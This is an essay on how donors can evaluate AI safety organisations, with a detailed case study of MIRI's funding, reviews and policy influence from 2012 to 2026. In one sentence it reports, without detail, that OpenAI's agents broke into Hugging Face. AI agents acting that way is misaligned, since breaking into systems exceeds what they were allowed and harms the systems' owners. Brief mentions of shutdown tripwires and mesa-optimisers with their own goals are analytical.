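That second reason doesn't apply to small donors, since $10,000 won't exhaust the good opportunities in either field. If research is worth twice as much as nets in expectation, a donor who splits equally achieves 25% less than one who gives everything to research. The world's giving is already divided between many causes, and one person's split hardly changes that. Fixed shares create another problem, which *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* calls inconsistent relative values. If there are excellent research projects this year and excellent health projects next year, a donor who insists on equal halves each year will do less for both causes than one who gives everything to research now and to health later. Splitting is easier to defend as a way of respecting two moral views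 than as a way of doing the most good.

Another option is to fund only organisations that can show somebody has used their work. Evidence of use reduces the error in an estimate, which can matter more than a higher estimate. If tracing an institute's influence lowers a claim of 1,000 times to 30 times, but also cuts the typical error from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of ten, the adjusted median rises from 2 to about 6. Asking for evidence also gives organisations a reason to be open. Karnofsky warned that if donors follow the highest estimate, charities will advertise impressive theories and keep quiet about their results.

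A strict rule requiring evidence of use would exclude new organisations and research that is ten years ahead of its time. It would have excluded most of the early work on interpretability, and it would favour research that companies already want and might have paid for themselves. Wide use doesn't prove benefit either, as with human feedback, which is among the most widely used safety research. Zabel's point about speed also applies, because an institute may have moved on to something else by the time an evaluator has traced a paper's influence. A donor could ask for evidence of use from any organisation more than three or four years old, and give younger ones smaller grants with a date for review.

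Donors can also let someone else choose. A fund's staff can read papers, interview developers and see confidential plans, work that would take a private donor months. Longview advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, and one of its staff says it uses cost-effectiveness estimates along with other methods. Smaller donors can give to a fund open to everyone.

Delegating to a fund saves time but doesn't remove the uncertainty. Fund managers choose the best-looking projects from a long list, so their choices will also tend to do worse than they expect. Many of them share the same friends, employers and beliefs about AI, so giving to three funds may provide less variety than it seems to. A donation can also pay for a grant that a larger funder would have made anyway. Fund managers have made a career of funding research, so a donor who thinks it does little to reduce the danger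 won't get an independent opinion from them. A donor can ask them which predictions they recorded when they made their older grants, how many came true, and which grants they now regret.

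## One institute from 2012 to 2026: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Donors can compare early evaluations of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with what it did over the next decade, which is rare for a research organisation, because evaluators have been judging it in public since 2011. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first it mainly wrote about the dangers of AI and helped to host a conference. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research.

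### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the institute's staff for GiveWell. The first project they described was a panel of experts who would sort out the research on subjects such as diet. GiveWell (2011) also published Karnofsky's exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. Tallinn wanted it to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI system if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that nobody could say what such tools were worth, since nobody knew how long it would be before they were used. Karnofsky replied that this uncertainty was his objection.

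The following year, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. The institute hoped to work out how to give an extremely intelligent AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals that match human values. Even if it succeeded by its own standards and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked its reasoning, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at more than 90%, because one mistake could be fatal and nobody could test the theory first.

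Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, finds the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to you, whereas an agent acts by itself. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. Some readers replied that a self-driving car can't wait for its passenger to approve each turn.

His third objection was that the institute's plans depended on a very specific story in which AI suddenly overtakes people. He thought there was an over 90% chance that its idea of Friendliness would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Together, his two figures imply less than a 1% chance that the theory would both matter and work.

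Many supporters argued that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction justified funding the institute, and the arithmetic supports this. The institute's budget in 2009 was $541,080. If malaria nets save one life per $5,000, then at today's population, spending that budget on the institute would save as many lives in expectation as spending it on nets if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 77 million. Karnofsky rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's Mugging, and noted that the institute's leading figures, including Yudkowsky, didn't accept it either.

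The rest of the critique, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* reprints, was about the organisation, which had few impressive endorsements and published little for the size of its staff. Its targets were vague, such as "publish more papers". In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from it, 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky complained that the staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and training in rationality, and that Yudkowsky seemed to be concentrating on popular books. He advised donors who cared about the danger to put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for a better organisation.

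Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, replied that Karnofsky's objections were either correct, especially those about its past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in its writings. He added that the institute was making comprehensive changes. Karnofsky counted the reply in the institute's favour.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate of work on AI risk, a change he describes in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any subject this important must have experts. Since few of them endorsed the institute, he had concluded that they probably had strong arguments against it that they hadn't bothered to publish.

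After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that most were uninterested in the question but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky thought was very similar to the institute's, though clearer. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem, and the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky. None of the AI researchers used Karnofsky's argument about tools. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, also suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. A conference on AI safety in early 2015 confirmed his new view.

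In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. A lack of endorsements is weak evidence against an organisation if the people who could endorse it have never examined its arguments. AI companies now sell agents, contrary to his expectation about tools.

Karnofsky's change of mind was mostly about the danger. He thought the institute had become better run, but he did not say that its research had proved valuable. He also listed his social circle as a minor influence. He was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI that year.

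### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to choose five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff. Four technical advisers took part in the review, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers. Four of the submissions were papers, and two advisers and one or two external reviewers read each one. The fifth existed only as a presentation, so no external reviewer saw it. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.

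Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the five results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, a rate of about $2.5 million per 18 months, though the money also paid for other work.

One paper, about a program that replaces itself with a new version, impressed the reviewers more. The program should first check a proof that the new version is safe, and the new version will have to do the same for its own successor. Gödel's incompleteness theorems are an obstacle, because a consistent logical system strong enough for this can't prove its own consistency. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar dealt with this by having each version approve a successor that uses a slightly weaker system. If the first version starts with strong enough assumptions about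 infinite sets, the chain of versions can be as long as you like, but it always ends.

The outside reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer also noted that the paper hadn't tested its method on an actual self-updating program. Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the paper with other approaches to AI safety. One called it "fairly typical" and the other "less promising than usual". Both doubted that real AI systems would reason by proving theorems. A donor who looked only at technical quality would have picked this paper as MIRI's best and missed the main objection to it.

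Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, answered the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, but thought that a system relying on rules of thumb will fail if those rules approximate a method that can't work even in theory. He also conceded that two of the other papers weren't particularly compelling on their own. One gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that respects logic. For instance, the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 100%. The other gave a method that learns from patterns, so that after seeing many digits of pi, it would consider a distant digit equally likely to be a 3 or a 5. MIRI researchers had since combined both aims in a more general method called logical induction, the result that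 no outsider had reviewed.

A MIRI staff member later complained that Open Philanthropy had left out the only one of MIRI's submitted papers that was written for academics. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that if MIRI had knowingly submitted weak papers to a review of its technical quality, it had made a surprising mistake.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the ideas. If so, the review should hardly change a donor's mind. For example, a donor might think there is a 50% chance that the progress is real, and expect reviewers to be unimpressed 80% of the time if it is and 95% of the time if it isn't. A poor review would then lower the chance that the progress is real only to 46%. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects the longest, was also the most optimistic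 of the advisers. He may have understood the work better or, having worked with MIRI's researchers before, shared its assumptions.

### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI's research, so it recommended $500,000 for one year instead. MIRI (2016) announced this as the largest grant it had received to date.

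Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to align an AI system's goals with human values since 2001, when almost nobody else was, and Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some money for this early work. MIRI had also inspired or helped other researchers, and might do so again in unforeseeable ways. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Rewarding early work may encourage other people to start early on neglected problems, but donors can't infer from such a reward what further funding will achieve.

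Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI had done harm, because its undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid to be associated with it.

To renew the grant again in two years' time, it said it would probably need to see a stronger case from MIRI that its mathematics was relevant, impressive results from a newer programme on machine learning, or some new benefit of another kind. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it recommended a new grant before the two years were up, of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, about half of MIRI's budget. Good Ventures lists a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years.

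The main new evidence in 2017 was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. On the donor's assumptions above, a reviewer is impressed 20% of the time if the progress is real and 5% if it isn't, so a single good review would raise the probability that the progress is real from 46% to 77%. But a funder who asks ten reviewers has a 40% chance of getting at least one good review even if the progress isn't real. Open Philanthropy did not say how many reviewers it had asked, and its own advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance.

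Open Philanthropy justified the larger grant by saying that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. This looks like the argument Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, except for the size of the chance. He had come to believe that MIRI's staff didn't rely on tiny probabilities and could give positive reasons for chances of at least 1% or 10%. A donor can accept a bet at those odds without falling for Pascal's mugging, but this defence depends on whether "nontrivial" meant 5% or 0.05%, and Open Philanthropy gave no number.

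### From private research to a popular book

For a time, MIRI gave donors a way to check its progress. In March 2018, its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) forecast how much progress MIRI would make that year in each of five research areas. Soares had made such forecasts before. In November, MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) said that the institute would keep new results private by default. Larks had worried that a policy like this would leave donors with little to rely on except the researchers' word.

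MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) mentioned the new policy and opened the year's fundraiser. In its fundraising post, MIRI described its recent public results as relatively small and said it had so far added two of the ten research staff it hoped to hire by the end of 2019. Donors still had reasons to give, as Larks's *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018) described MIRI as the largest group working purely on existential risk from AI, doing mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce.

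In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that it had made only limited progress on the research directions it began in 2017, and that its leaders were looking for more promising plans. Few organisations admit this about their main programme, and the admission saved donors from guessing. But because so much of the work was private, outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas had been bad, the researchers had been too few, or the problem was too hard.

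By early 2024 MIRI had put policy work and public communication ahead of research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban. In 2012 Karnofsky had cited Yudkowsky's interest in popular books as a sign that the institute had lost sight of its goals.

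### What is known about its effect on Congress

The best-documented link from the book to a lawmaker concerns Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Mowshowitz wrote in autumn 2026 that the book itself had convinced Casar of the danger of extinction. He also quoted a magazine interview in which Soares said that he used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, but that when he later went to Washington to meet one representative, about six came in to ask him questions such as how much time was left.

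Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders were then preparing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, the act would permanently prohibit AI that people can't control and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar also wants a treaty with China. These aims are close to the book's, and he is well placed to promote them because he leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that he will meet the incoming Speaker of the House every week.

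The link to Casar falls between weak and moderate on the scale for tracing influence. Mowshowitz is sympathetic to the authors and doesn't quote Casar crediting them. Casar's bill also has several rival explanations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in September a researcher left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Casar spoke that month at a rally-like assembly in Washington organised by another group, the Future of Life Institute (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026). In an interview with WYSO, he cited a poll in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban (*Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, 2026).

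Mowshowitz says the book prepared Casar and others to react when these events came. An evaluator could test this by asking Casar's staff when he read the book and what he had planned to do about AI before then. Even if the book influenced Casar, the bill would have to become law to affect risk, and President Trump has called warnings of an AI catastrophe a "hoax".

### What each method would have told a donor

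| Method | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting papers | Very few for the size of the staff | Two of Larks's five favourite papers that year | Little to count, because most results were private |
| Expert review | Few endorsements, but few experts had looked | Competent work of doubtful relevance | Possible only for reviewers whom MIRI trusted |
| Tracing use | A few donors and writers had taken up its ideas | It had helped bring a major funder into the field | Other researchers were using its ideas about hidden goals |
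| Theory of change | Too vague to fail | Likely to fail if deep learning led to powerful AI soon | MIRI itself reported that its main plan wasn't working |

Paper counts would have misled a donor most. They were low in 2012, when MIRI's ideas were about to spread, and higher in 2016, when it was producing mathematics its leaders later moved away from. In 2020 the count reflected only MIRI's policy of secrecy.

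The most useful warning about the mathematics came from expert review in 2016, when Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Every leading AI model now uses deep learning. A donor could have written that condition down in 2016 and reconsidered in 2020, when GPT-3 showed how far the technique had come. But in 2012, a donor who relied on experts would have mistaken their lack of interest for a considered judgement, as Karnofsky did.

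Tracing use would have found MIRI's largest known effect, its influence on Open Philanthropy. The funder acknowledged that its early conversations with the institute had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk, and eventually to make it a focus. This is moderate evidence, because Karnofsky gave more weight to Bostrom's book and the 2015 conference. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, plans to commit $1 billion in 2026. If MIRI deserves credit for 1% of that, its share is $10 million, six times what it spent in 2015. This is a benefit only if the money reduces the risk from AI.

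A later example is the 2019 paper on "inner alignment" by Evan Hubinger and his co-authors, which introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for AI systems with goals of their own. MIRI had announced it in the 2018 fundraising post. An evaluator who traced the paper's use in 2020 would have found people outside MIRI working on the problem, while MIRI was publishing little and its main programme was stalling.

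### Whether the research money was wasted

The strongest argument that donors wasted their money concerns the mathematics. Reviewers doubted its relevance in 2016, MIRI reported limited progress on its next programme in 2020, and the safeguards that developers now use came from elsewhere. If donors had stopped giving in 2016, little influential work would have been lost apart from the paper on inner alignment. But a funder who backs long shots expects most of them to fail, so one failed programme doesn't prove that funding it was a bad decision.

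MIRI's defenders can argue that the research made the later work possible. Because of it, Yudkowsky and Soares could tell lawmakers that they had spent years trying to solve the problem and had concluded that nobody was close. They also learned something from failing, though the failure of one approach is weak evidence that every other approach will fail.

This defence depends on what would have happened without the mathematics. MIRI had explained why a powerful AI might have dangerous goals well before it turned to technical research in 2013. Bostrom's readers would have recognised those explanations, which date from years when MIRI's budget was much smaller, and the 2025 book restates them for the public. The Future of Life Institute has brought senators from both parties to its events without a comparable mathematical programme. So the early writing probably contributed much more to MIRI's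 present influence than the later papers. Interviews with the lawmakers Soares met could show whether his years of research made them trust him more.

The worry that safety advocates helped start the AI race also applies to MIRI. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to tease a critic, and both companies might have appeared anyway. But if he is even partly right, MIRI helped start the companies whose work it now wants governments to stop. A donor would then have to weigh the safety funding MIRI brought forward against the AI development it brought forward, and no one has measured either.
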